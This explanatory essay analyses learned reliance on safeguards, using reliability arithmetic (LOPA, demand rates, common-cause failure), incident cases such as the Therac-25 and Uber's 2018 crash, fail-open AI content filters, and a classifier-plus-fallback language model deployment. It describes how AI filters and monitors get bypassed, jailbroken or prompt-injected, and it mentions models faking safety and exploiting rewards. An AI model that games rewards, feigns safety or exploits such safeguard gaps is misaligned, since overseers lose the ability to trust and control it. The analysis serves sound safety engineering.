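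The later repair moved the Gripen closer to that standard. FlightGlobal reported that new software added 11 filters, which limited the pilot's stick commands as the control surfaces approached their maximum speed. Extra computers would not have fixed the problem, because they would have run the same control laws and moved the same surfaces.

Unstable aircraft show that engineers can reasonably give up self-sufficiency for performance, but their stabilisers are in constant use, unlike a safeguard that acts rarely. Every flight exercises the stabiliser, so many faults show up in ordinary operation, and designers know that it needs redundancy. Constant use still tests only the conditions that pilots encounter, which is how the Gripen's flaw persisted until an air display. An emergency brake that acts once a year can stay broken for months while the system appears to work normally.

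## How reliance changes the arithmetic of layered protection

The harm from a hidden fault in a safeguard depends on how many times the component needs the safeguard before someone finds the fault. Chemical engineers have a standard calculation for this, which gives a first estimate of how much more dangerous a system becomes when a component relies on its safeguard.

### Multiplying the layers

Chemical plants usually estimate accident frequency with *layer of protection analysis* (LOPA). *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) dates its general use to a textbook published in 2001. An analyst estimates how often something goes wrong, then multiplies this by the probability that each protective layer fails to respond. Suppose a control valve sticks open once in ten years, the alarm fails one time in ten and the automatic shutdown fails one time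 in a hundred. The analyst expects one accident every 10,000 years. Nuclear risk assessments combine the frequency of an initial fault with the failure probabilities of the safety systems in much the same way.

With a single safeguard, the accident rate is the demand rate *D* multiplied by the safeguard's *probability of failure on demand* (PFD), the average probability that it does not work when needed. For equipment that is either working or broken, the PFD is the fraction of time the equipment is broken, which Rushton calls the fractional dead time in *The Selection of Trip System Configuration*.

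If an emergency brake develops hidden faults at a rate of λ per year and engineers test it every *T* years, a fault has existed for *T*/2 years on average when a test finds it. The brake's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is therefore about λ*T*/2, the formula in *Partial Proof Testing Example* from Britain's Health and Safety Executive. A brake that develops a fault once a century on average and is tested every year has a PFD of about 0.005.

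### Low demand and high demand

Multiplying the demand rate by the probability of failure on demand (PFD) gives absurd answers when demands are frequent. King (2013), in *SIL Determination*, considers a safeguard that breaks once in 25 years and has a PFD of 0.02. With one demand every ten years, the expected accident rate is 0.002 a year. With 100 demands a year, the same calculation gives two accidents a year, although the safeguard breaks only once in 25 years.

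A better formula has to allow for what happens after an accident. Suppose that demands arrive at random, and that engineers repair the safeguard as soon as a test or an accident reveals a fault. Each fault can then cause at most one accident. If a fault appears when a time *u* remains until the next test, the probability that a demand arrives before the test is 1 − e<sup>−*Du*</sup>. The fault is equally likely to appear at any point in the interval, so the average probability is

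(1/*T*) ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*T*</sup> (1 − e<sup>−*Du*</sup>) d*u* = 1 − (1 − e<sup>−*DT*</sup>)/(*DT*)

Multiplying by the rate at which faults appear gives the accident rate:

*h* = λ[1 − (1 − e<sup>−*DT*</sup>)/(*DT*)]

This holds when repairs are quick and faults are rare compared with tests. The table uses the brake above, with λ = 0.01 per year and *T* = 1 year.

| Demands per year | Accidents per year, simple multiplication | Accidents per year, full formula |
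|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.0037 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.0090 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.0099 |

The two methods agree when demands are rare. When demands are frequent, almost every fault causes an accident before a test can find it, so the accident rate levels off at λ. King uses a slightly simpler formula, λ(1 − e<sup>−*DT*/2</sup>), which treats every fault as lasting half an interval. It has the same limits and is never more than about 15% higher.

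IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, sets separate targets for low-demand and high-demand operation. In *low-demand* operation, with no more than one demand a year, the target is a probability of failure on demand (PFD). In *high-demand* operation, the target is the rate at which the safeguard itself fails dangerously. The once-a-year boundary does not depend on how often engineers test the safeguard. The 1998 edition also counted a safeguard as high-demand if it faced more than two demands per test interval (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025, *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*). At two demands per test interval, multiplying the demand rate by the PFD gives an accident rate of λ, the safeguard's dangerous failure rate.

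The accident rate has a ceiling only if the system stops whenever its safeguard is not working. Eisinger, Oliveira and colleagues (2015), in *Safety Instrumented Systems operated in the Intermediate Demand Mode*, simulated a safeguard with two channels, either of which could prevent an accident. When the system kept running while both channels were under repair, the accident rate continued to rise with the demand rate. Similarly, a car that relies on its automatic brake will crash at the first barrier if it is driven while the brake is being repaired, and so will a replacement car driven without a working brake.

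### What a reliant component does to the demand rate

Industrial safeguards usually face few demands. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) gives a common range of one every 10 years to one every 10,000 years. These low rates depend on the equipment operating safely without the safeguard's help. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) notes that to keep demands to one a year, the equipment and its controls must fail dangerously no more than once a year.

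Suppose the barrier car makes 1,000 runs a year, with the same automatic brake and annual test. If the self-braking program brakes too late once in 10,000 runs, it places 0.1 demands a year on the automatic brake, while the brake-reliant program places 1,000. The full formula gives 0.0005 accidents a year for the self-braking car and 0.01 for the brake-reliant car. Relying on the brake therefore makes the demand rate 10,000 times as high but the accident rate only about 21 times as high.

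Reliance also makes testing less useful. Daily tests would cut the self-braking car's accident rate by a factor of about 350 but the brake-reliant car's by only a third, because the brake-reliant car usually reaches a barrier before the next test. HSE's rule of thumb is that *D* × *T* should be far below 1. To meet it, the brake-reliant car would need a test roughly every hour, which would lower its accident rate to 0.00055 a year, close to that of the self-braking car with annual tests.

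Software can run a test every hour, but the test may check only part of the safeguard. In an HSE example, a shutdown valve has a PFD of 0.032 when engineers test it fully every four years. Adding a partial test every three months lowers the PFD to 0.015. Running the partial test every hour would lower it only to 0.014, because the partial test cannot detect the remaining faults. In the car, an electronic check might confirm that the sensor and computer respond without showing that the brake pads still grip.

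Frequent full tests are often impractical. Lundteigen and colleagues calculated how often operators would have to test a pressure safeguard to meet a fixed accident target. With 20 demands a year, the safeguard needed about 36 tests a year, and a target ten times stricter required 359. They consider testing at that rate unrealistic and expect it to wear out the equipment.

King describes a plant where engineers expected few demands on a pressure safeguard, but the operating team estimated 22 a year. At that rate, the analysis starts with the safeguard's failure and counts only the layers that act afterwards, here a bursting disc and a relief valve that each failed one time in a hundred. With these layers and a 20% chance of ignition, the plant could meet its target of one explosion in a million years even if the safeguard failed as often as once in 20 years.

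The same reasoning applies to a component that calls on its safeguard many times a year. Making the component somewhat more careful, so that it needs the safeguard 500 times a year instead of 1,000, hardly changes the accident rate. To lower that rate, the designer has to improve the safeguard, add another layer behind it, or train a component that seldom needs it.

An analyst also needs to know which situation applies, but the demand rate may be only a prediction. *The Unverifiable Demand Rate*, a paper from the safety consultancy exida, calculates that demands above the assumed rate can push accidents to nearly ten times the tolerable limit, even though the safeguard meets its specification. Retraining a learned component could raise the demand rate this way without any change to the safeguard, so engineers would need to measure the rate again after each update.

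In Eisinger and colleagues' simulations, a demand could reveal that one channel had failed while the other still prevented the accident. When scheduled tests were infrequent, the accident rate fell over part of the range as demands became more frequent. This benefit depends on operators checking both channels after each demand, because a successful intervention can hide a fault in one of them. If a safeguard has only one channel, demands can't reveal a fault in time, because the first demand after the fault causes the accident.

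### Safeguards that miss a fixed share of cases

The ceiling applies to safeguards that break and need repair. A classifier, a program that sorts inputs or outputs into categories such as safe and dangerous, can miss a dangerous case while working exactly as its developers built it. If it misses a share *q* of cases, the accident rate is simply

*h* = *Dq*

When a safeguard has a fixed chance of failing on each demand, the accident rate has no ceiling as demands become more frequent, because there is no fault to repair after an accident and the next case has the same chance of getting through. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* discusses, in relation to software, both this kind of probability and the average chance that a system is already in a failed state when a demand arrives.

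Suppose the barrier car's automatic brake uses a camera that fails to recognise one barrier in 1,000. The self-braking car, with 0.1 demands a year on the brake, would hit an unrecognised barrier once every 10,000 years, while the brake-reliant car would hit one every year. Reliance now raises the accident rate by the full factor of 10,000.

*Why 'Hazardous Event Rate' Matters*, a guide from the chipmaker Analog Devices, does a similar calculation for a machine that places one demand an hour on its safeguard. If the safeguard failed on one demand in ten, there would be an accident about once per shift. The guide uses this result to show that probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the wrong measure for high-demand equipment. But the same calculation would be correct for a classifier that misses one dangerous case in ten.

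Most AI safeguards can fail either because the classifier misses a case or because the computer running it crashes. The total accident rate is roughly the sum of the rates from these two causes. If the safeguard is needed 1,000 times a year and its hardware fails once a century, misses cause more accidents than hardware faults when the classifier misses more than about one case in 100,000. Below that miss rate, better hardware would help more than a better classifier.

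The miss rate may also change, because it depends on which cases the component produces. Training can shift these towards the classifier's blind spots if outputs the classifier misses earn more reward. Langlois and Everitt's agent found such a blind spot when it learned to behave well in the simulated check and then exploited the reward in the real task. A component like this raises both *D* and *q*.

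### One cause that defeats several layers

Adding a second safeguard can greatly reduce the risk. If the barrier car has two automatic brakes, each with a PFD of 0.005, and engineers test both together, the probability that neither works on demand is (λ*T*)²/3, or 0.000033, which is 150 times lower than with one brake. This figure holds only if the brakes fail independently. A *common-cause failure*, such as a software error in both brakes or a power cut, would disable them together.

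The *beta-factor model* divides each brake's faults into two groups. A share β of them disable both brakes at once, and the rest affect only one. The combined PFD is then approximately

PFD = [(1 − β)λ*T*]²/3 + βλ*T*/2

If β is 10%, the PFD is 0.00053, which is only about nine times lower than with one brake. Shared faults account for 95% of it, so a third brake vulnerable to the same faults would barely help. Rushton says this is why industry makes limited use of three-channel safeguards when only money is at stake.

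With 1,000 runs a year, a second brake would still cut the brake-reliant car's accident rate from about 0.01 a year to 0.0011. That is roughly twice the rate of the self-braking car with one brake. Reducing β would lower the brake-reliant car's rate further.

People can also be a shared cause of failure. In *Risk Analysis Applied to Flameproofing of Diesel Exhaust Systems*, Mogan, Gray and Stewart (1975) studied mining vehicles that pass their exhaust through water to stop a backfire from igniting gas in the mine. One device shuts off the engine if the water runs low, and another if the exhaust gets too hot. A driver who runs out of water far from a refill point has a reason to disable both, so they counted the two devices as one in that situation. With hypothetical failure rates and inspections every five weeks, this reduced the expected time between dangerous events for one vehicle from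 1.34 million years to about 58,000.

### Why reliance makes failures dependent

Learned reliance can make a component's behavior depend on its safeguard even if the two share no hardware, software or power supply. Training a component behind a safeguard can leave its mistakes uncorrected, so the component is most likely to act unsafely in the situations the safeguard has handled well.

Suppose a car's automatic brake acts only on icy roads, and 1% of approaches to a barrier are icy. A driving program trained with this brake learns to brake on dry roads but not on ice. Later, the brake's ice detector deteriorates and misses half the icy approaches.

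The program fails to brake on 1% of approaches, and the detector fails on 0.5%. The detector fails only on icy approaches, and the program never brakes on ice, so the car crashes whenever the detector fails, which is one approach in 200. An analyst who assumed the two failures were independent would multiply their rates and expect one crash in 20,000 approaches, a hundredth of the actual rate.

The probability that both layers fail is the probability that the safeguard fails multiplied by the probability that the component acts unsafely *given that the safeguard has failed*. For the icy road, the second probability is 100%, not 1%, so the program adds no protection and an analyst should count the two layers as one.

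A self-sufficient program might also drive worse on ice, so its failures would correlate somewhat with the detector's, but reliance makes the correlation much stronger.

The dependence can be favourable as long as the safeguard behaves as it did in training. If the brake never worked on dry roads during training, the program has learned to brake there itself, which covers the safeguard's gap. Tests of the complete system may then show no accidents, but the system becomes dangerous if the safeguard develops a new gap.

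A second mistake is to take the component's failure rate from tests with the safeguard on. The filter-trained policy in *CBF-RL* failed in 1.2% of layouts with its filter and 61.3% without it. If the filter were absent in 1% of runs, an analyst using the 1.2% rate would expect a failure without the filter in about one run in 8,300, when the correct rate of 61.3% gives one in 163.

Standard methods can miss this kind of dependence. Chemical Processing, a trade magazine, warns that most methods for setting safety targets assume that demands and protective layers are wholly independent, and that the risk is substantially higher than intended if they aren't. IEC (2010), part 6 of IEC 61508, gives a method for quantifying common-cause failures that covers hardware-related causes. Engineers could review the barrier car's wiring, sensors and power supplies, find nothing shared, and still miss that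 the driving program never learned to brake. They would need to look at how the program was trained, or run the on/off test in the conditions where the safeguard has been most active.

### Do AI safety techniques fail together?

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask whether techniques for making AI systems safe have the same weaknesses. If ten techniques each fail with probability 0.1 and are independent, the probability that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, the probability is 0.1, the same as with a single technique.

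Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven conditions that could make them fail. Three of the techniques fit easily into current training methods. One trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, another uses an AI's judgements, and the third uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions:

- AI capabilities advance too far or too suddenly.
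- Models learn early in training to pretend to be safe.
- Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, causes bad behaviour more widely.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Models apply their safety training in dangerous ways in new situations.

Some other techniques share fewer weaknesses. In *debate*, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which could expose a model that is pretending to be safe. *Representation engineering* changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity, and Dung and Mai expect it to share only one of debate's weaknesses, the last on the list. Nobody has yet shown that debate works in a highly capable general model, so this pairing remains a proposal.

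These are judgements based on theory and earlier research, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. Two techniques with the same weakness could still fail at different times, so the comparison cannot be used to estimate β. It also covers only methods that shape the model itself, not monitoring or other outside controls. It does give a reason to doubt that several similar training methods amount to several layers, and so to want a separate safeguard. Training the model to rely on that safeguard would reduce the independence that made it worth adding.

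The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, finds in its second Key Update (2025) that combining safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring strengthens overall protection and limits the impact of any single failure. The 2026 report illustrates this with a "Swiss cheese diagram", according to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*. Each layer is a slice with holes that the other slices can cover. For example, developers may train a model to refuse harmful requests and also filter its inputs and outputs.

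The Swiss cheese diagram of layered protection is reassuring if the holes in each slice are in unrelated places. A component trained behind a safeguard tends to have its holes where the safeguard is solid. The stack may therefore have no gap when tested, but almost any new hole in the safeguard will line up with one in the component.

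## How safeguards come to be missing or ineffective

A system can lose its safeguard in several ways, some much easier to notice than others. If the loss raises an alarm, the system can slow down or stop before it needs protection. Otherwise, the component continues as though the safeguard were still there.

### Reusing a component without its old protection

A component can lose its safeguard when engineers move it to a system without one. The move doesn't break anything, so nothing alerts them to the loss. This happened with the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that reused some software from better-protected machines. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the machine's history from lawsuits and government records.

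The Therac-25 treated tumours with either electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it needed an electron beam about 100 times stronger than the one for electron treatment. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each mode. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient could receive an enormous dose.

An *interlock* is a device that stops a machine from operating unless a condition is met. The earlier Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks and circuits that monitored the electron beam independently of the computer. For the Therac-25, the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), moved many of these functions into software and left out some of the hardware. It reused program routines from the Therac-20 and the even older Therac-6. Its 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors, on the grounds that testing had reduced them.

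Hospitals installed 11 of the machines, and six patients received massive overdoses. A typical single treatment is about 200 rads (the rad was the unit of radiation dose at the time).

| Date | Place | Estimated dose (rads) | AECL's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | Told the hospital that the suspected fault was impossible |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Suspected a faulty switch and modified the machines |
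| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown | Said the machine could not have caused the injury |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Said an overdose was impossible and suggested an electrical problem |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Up to 25,000 | Reproduced the fault after the hospital explained how |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Found a different software fault |

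Both Tyler patients died from their overdoses. The last Yakima patient, who already had terminal cancer, died from complications related to his.

At Tyler, the operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets. If she finished correcting the entry within that time, one part of the program moved the turntable to the electron position while another kept the beam settings for X-rays. The screen then showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose far below the prescribed one. In March, she pressed the key to continue, as operators routinely did. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days.

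After the second Tyler accident, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could reproduce the error. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, then looked for the same fault in his Therac-20. He had noticed that it blew fuses and tripped breakers whenever new students started using it, sometimes three times a week, and then ran for months without trouble. The students edited their entries in unusual ways, some of which triggered the same software fault. Independent circuits had kept the Therac-20's beam off each time, so the fault was only a nuisance.

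Each blown fuse was an intervention by the hardware, but nobody had recognised it as a sign that the software was dangerous. The Therac software did not learn, but its dependence on the hardware arose in a similar way to learned reliance. The hardware prevented the software's mistakes from causing harm, so nobody had a pressing reason to find and fix them.

AECL could have detected the missing protection before any patient was treated, by listing what each old interlock did and checking what would replace it. The Tyler fault was not found until ten months after the first accident. The software could not have compensated for the missing protection, because it had no independent measurement of the turntable's position. A consultant and Canadian regulators asked for one in autumn 1985, but AECL did not install it at the time. The eventual redesign added hardware safeguards against software errors.

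Keeping an old interlock does not guarantee that it stays independent. Leveson's 30-year retrospective, *The Therac-25*, notes that software often controls the hardware backups that remain in use. Language models can also lose their safeguards when they are reused, since anyone who obtains a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters.

### Switching a safeguard off deliberately

Engineers may disable a safeguard because it interferes with the component they are testing. In March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes several limits on the car's emergency braking.

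The car was a Volvo XC90 with its own collision warning and automatic emergency brake, both able to detect pedestrians. Both switched off whenever Uber's driving system took control. Volvo and Uber considered Volvo's systems incompatible with Uber's because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands.

Uber's system could brake too, but its engineers worried that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary stops. The system therefore delayed braking for one second when avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than a set limit. During that second, the system checked the hazard and the human operator could take over, but it did not alert the operator when the delay began. Afterwards, it would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that would prevent the collision entirely.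 Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected the woman, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification kept changing, and each change discarded the record of her movement |
| 1.2 | The system recognised an emergency and started the one-second delay |
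| 0.2 | The delay ended, and the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator took hold of the wheel, at 39 mph |

The speeds in the report imply that the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began. Police tests showed that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres, ignoring the time the brakes take to respond. Immediate full braking might have prevented the collision, and would at least have greatly reduced the speed of impact.

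Volvo simulated how its own system would have responded, assuming its sensors worked ideally. The system would have braked 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement. In the other three, the car would have hit her at less than 10 mph.

Uber relied on the operator to make up for these limits. She had to watch the road and the driving system with her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, take over in an emergency, and record unusual events on a tablet. Until about five months before the crash, a second person had handled the recording. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding. But the operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving.

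The NTSB treats this as a typical effect of automation as well as one person's misconduct. People monitor automated systems poorly, and they are more likely to miss a failure when failures are rare. A component that fails less often can therefore make a human safeguard less effective. If the component also relies on that person to handle the remaining emergencies, the system may not be safer even though it has fewer of them.

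Uber knew the brake was disabled because it had designed the car that way, but nobody noticed the operator's inattention during the drive. Supervisors rarely checked the camera recordings of her. After the crash, Uber installed a system that alerts operators when they look away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. The same signal could make the driving software slow down or pull over, although the NTSB describes only the warnings to people.

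Uber also showed that it could have used both braking systems together. It moved its radars to another frequency, worked with Volvo on rules for conflicting brake commands, and kept Volvo's emergency brake on when testing resumed. It removed the one-second delay as well, and reported no increase in false alarms at its new maximum speed of 25 mph.

### When the filter fails and the service continues

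A *fail-open* system keeps running when its safeguard breaks, while a *fail-closed* system stops. As of April 2026, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which gives businesses access to language models, fails open. Its content filter normally checks both the user's prompt and the model's answer. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filter is down or cannot finish in time, the service still completes the request without filtering.

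The unfiltered response arrives with status code 200, the usual code for a successful web request. The filtering results include an error entry with the message "The contents are not filtered". Microsoft advises developers to check for this entry, which allows an application to withhold the answer or try again. Without this check, the application will pass the answer on as if it had been filtered.

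Warning the model in time is harder because the filter can fail on an answer the model has already written. The warning would then help only with later requests. The application is better placed to act if it receives the complete answer before showing it. If it displays the answer as the model writes it, the user may see unfiltered text before the application finds the error.

Failing closed would prevent this but make the service less available. Suppose the model and the filter each work 99.9% of the time, and their failures are independent. A fail-closed service is then available about 99.8% of the time, which means nearly nine more hours of downtime a year than the model would have alone. A fail-open service avoids that extra downtime but leaves one answer in 1,000 unfiltered.

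With a million requests a day, about 1,000 answers would go out unfiltered. If the model produced a dangerous answer to one request in 10,000, an unfiltered one would reach a user every ten days on average. Failing closed would block it, but would also refuse about 10,000 requests in that time. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm a dangerous answer could do. If the model relied on its filter and produced dangerous answers 100 times as often, failing closed would refuse about 100 requests for each dangerous answer it blocked.

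Ordinary web filters give administrators the same choice. Websense's *Providing system information* describes one that lets them permit or block traffic when the filtering service does not respond in time. The gateway then keeps checking whether the service has returned, so the system detects the outage even if users don't notice it.

Administrators can also make a fail-closed system fail-open under pressure from users. On a forum run by the security company Check Point, an administrator posting as Dan_Roddy described complaints that web traffic had stopped. A timeout in the service that categorises websites was blocking requests. The administrator switched the setting to allow all requests and wrote "Problem solved". The change restored access but removed the visible sign that the filter was failing. One forum post is not enough to establish how common this is, but administrators have an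 incentive to make the change, because users notice a blocked request immediately and may never notice an unfiltered one.

A filter can also work on one route to a model and be missing from another. Varshney (2025), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum, responded to a customer whose custom filter worked in the test interface but not when an agent called the same model. An on/off test in the test interface would have misled the customer, because the deployed route was already running without the filter. The customer could have caught this before launch by taking a harmless test prompt that the filter should block and sending it through every route.

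Even a filter that runs on every request may change without warning. A Microsoft customer, jaehyung1.lee (2026), reported that Microsoft's filter had started giving lower severity ratings to content it used to block. The customer couldn't tell whether the filter had become more accurate or less sensitive, and asked Microsoft whether it kept a log of changes. Running a fixed set of test prompts every day would reveal such a change, though someone would still have to judge whether it was an improvement.

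### A filter with inaccurate information

A filter can run at every step and still fail because its information is wrong. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* measured how much a robot's safety depends on its filter having accurate positions for nearby objects.

The robots were simulated arms controlled by vision-language-action policies. A policy proposed half a second of movement, and the filter tested it in a *world model*, a program that predicts an action's effects. A movement was unsafe if it pushed an unrelated object more than 5 millimetres, used excessive force, made the arm collide with itself or tilted a carried object too far. If the proposal was unsafe, the filter tested 15 alternatives from the same policy and chose the one with the fewest predicted violations. If all were unsafe, lifting the arm clear was also an option.

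The safety gains of 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points mentioned earlier came from a filter whose world model was an exact copy of the simulator. The study then added random errors to the positions of objects that the robot was not touching. With a median error of 3.18 millimetres, the filter lost 70% of its gain on the LIBERO-Spatial task set and 34% on LIBERO-10, although the LIBERO-10 estimate was too uncertain to rule out no loss.

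Much of the losses came from the filter failing to raise alarms. It raised them only for new violations, so if an error made an object appear to have already moved more than 5 millimetres, the filter could not warn that the robot was about to push it. With this effect removed, the losses fell to 39% and 21%.

The filter could still detect danger well with position errors that made it poor at choosing a safe alternative. In a separate test on LIBERO-Spatial, with a median error of 2.35 millimetres, it still distinguished safe from unsafe proposals well. But when the original proposal was unsafe and a safe alternative existed, it chose a safe one only 61% of the time, compared with 100% with exact positions. Picking at random would have succeeded 28% of the time. These figures come from few decisions, but the difference matters for a safeguard that has to replace bad actions as well as flag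 them.

Good average accuracy can hide the problem. One program in the study estimated positions from camera images, with a median error of only 0.56 millimetres for objects unrelated to the task. Some of its errors were much larger, and it was less accurate for the objects the robot had to handle. With this program, the safety rate was 6.5 percentage points lower than with random errors of a similar median size. At a quarter of all decisions, its estimates made a safety rule appear to be broken already, which disabled the filter.

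A record of few interventions can mean that the filter has been silenced or that the robot is behaving well. The false readings are easier to detect. The robot made four decisions a second, so false readings occurred about once a second on average, and a monitor that counted them could raise an alarm quickly. Engineers could more easily have the monitor stop the arm than warn the robot's policy. The policy's only inputs were images, the arm's position and the instruction, so warning it would require a further change.

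Even the exact filter was too slow for a real robot. When it had to test alternatives, it took five to eight seconds on the study's hardware, while the robot needed a new decision every quarter of a second. A safeguard this slow offers no protection unless the robot waits for it.

### A filter outside its design conditions

A filter may receive accurate readings and respond in time but rest on assumptions that no longer hold. The conditions under which its safety guarantee applies are called its *operational design domain*. Borquez and Fisac (2026), in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, tested a filter with outdated assumptions on simulated racing cars. The filter assumed a tyre friction of 1.05, and they lowered the friction to 0.6 without changing the filter's model.

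The filter limited how quickly the car could approach the track's edge. A permissive version let the car's clearance from the edge shrink by up to 55% at each step, and a cautious version by only 8%. Another version adjusted its limit between these two values according to how closely the track resembled the driving policy's earlier observations. The car drove 60 laps with each version at each friction level, on tracks with sharper corners than those the policy had trained on.

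| Filter | Crashes, expected friction | Lap time, expected friction | Crashes, low friction | Lap time, low friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 23.6 s | 60 | – |
| Permissive | 0 | 30.4 s | 10 | 31.9 s |
| Cautious | 0 | 31.4 s | 0 | 31.3 s |
| Adjusted by familiarity | 0 | 30.2 s | 0 | 30.8 s |

At the expected friction, the permissive and cautious filters were equally safe, but the cautious filter made each lap one second slower. Tests at that friction alone would make the permissive filter look better. The cautious filter's extra margin helped only when the friction assumption was wrong. Even then it did not guarantee safety, and it might also have failed on a slipperier track.

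Borquez and Fisac point out that a deployed system generally cannot detect when its filter's assumptions no longer hold. The permissive filter gave no warning before its crashes. Engineers can monitor a particular assumption. For instance, comparing how fast the car actually slows down with the filter's prediction would reveal poor grip after the first hard braking. That may be too late for a car approaching a barrier at full speed, and engineers need a separate check for every assumption they can think of.

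The adjustable filter did not detect the low friction either. It did well in this test because it became cautious at sharp corners, which were unfamiliar to the policy and happened to be where low friction was most dangerous and the filter was weakest.

The method assumes that a policy is more likely to act unsafely where it is less confident, but learned reliance could make this assumption false. A policy trained behind a filter may have reached the same dangerous corner thousands of times and proposed an unsafe speed each time, because the filter always corrected it. Similarly, the brake-reliant car is familiar with the road just before the barrier. A filter that reduced its safety margin in familiar surroundings would therefore leave the least margin where that car needs it most.

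## Language models deployed behind classifiers and fallback models

In June 2026, the AI company Anthropic released one language model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards stop it from answering many questions about hacking, biology and chemistry. Claude Mythos 5 has some of those safeguards lifted, and only approved organisations can use it. Both have the same *weights*, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, so any difference between them comes from the safeguards.

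In its launch announcement, Anthropic said that without safeguards, people could misuse Fable 5's abilities in areas such as cybersecurity to cause serious damage. Fable is therefore a case of conditional release, because the public can use the model only while the safeguards are in place. Separate evidence is needed to determine whether the model itself has learned to rely on them.

### How a request reaches the fallback

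The main safeguards are classifiers that look for misuse, including *jailbreaks*, which are attempts to get a model past its restrictions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, explains how a request about hacking passes through them:

1. A probe reads the model's internal activity while it handles the request. It screens all traffic and passes on anything that looks related to cybersecurity.
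2. A separate language model, trained to recognise harmful hacking requests, examines what the probe passed on.
3. The system combines the two verdicts and decides whether to block Fable's answer.
4. If it does, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead on most interfaces.

Users see a notice when the fallback model answers. Anthropic chose a fallback model over a plain refusal because most people would rather have an answer from Opus than none. At launch, Opus 4.8 also handled most questions about biology and chemistry, and requests that looked like attempts to copy Claude's abilities into a competing model.

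### A learned switch and an unproven fallback

The arrangement resembles Simplex, with Fable as the advanced controller and Opus 4.8 as the baseline. Engineers can verify a Simplex switch against a calculated set of recoverable states, but Anthropic's switch is itself a trained model, and they have no calculated limit on how often it will miss a dangerous request.

Anthropic relies on testing. Before the June launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak (one that works across many tasks). The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out such jailbreaks, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough to develop that it can catch people trying.

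Nobody has proved the fallback model, Opus 4.8, safe either, but the public could already use it. In Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, the classifiers fired so consistently that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8, so Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 gives hackers no additional help. Switching to Opus 4.8 only returns the user to a level of risk that Anthropic had already accepted, whereas full braking makes the barrier car safe.

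The fallback can also be worse than Fable at resisting *prompt injection*, an attack in which someone hides an instruction in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email, hoping the agent will obey it. The 5.1 card reports five prompt injection tests with the fallback active. The table shows the results before Anthropic added its defences against these attacks. The approximate figures are calculated from the card's percentages.

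| Test | Share handled by a fallback | Attack success on the fallback | Attack success on Fable 5.1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark | 23% | 1 of 1,653 | 4 of 5,471 |
| Automated attacker, coding | 95% | 9.8% | 0 of 369 |
| Stronger automated attacker, coding | 64% | about 89% | 0 of 2,826 |
| Automated attacker, computer use | 10% | 1 of about 280 | 1 of about 2,520 |
| Browser tasks | 16% | 21 of about 176 | 8 of about 924 |

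On the public benchmark, the fallback did no harm. In the computer-use test, where the agent works through a graphical interface, only two attacks succeeded, too few for a comparison. In the two coding tests and the browser test, most or all of the successful attacks went through the fallback. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the fallback because the classifiers determined which requests it received, and some of the attacks had been developed against older Claude models that probably resemble it. Adding probes for injected instructions cut the stronger attacker's overall success from 57% to 13%, and no browser attack succeeded against the full set of protections.

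The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, concluded from these results that the safety mechanism is the weakest part of the system. That conclusion is fair for prompt injection but not for hacking, where the fallback does what Anthropic wants. Anthropic chose this fallback with one danger in mind, but a fallback must handle every danger present when it takes over.

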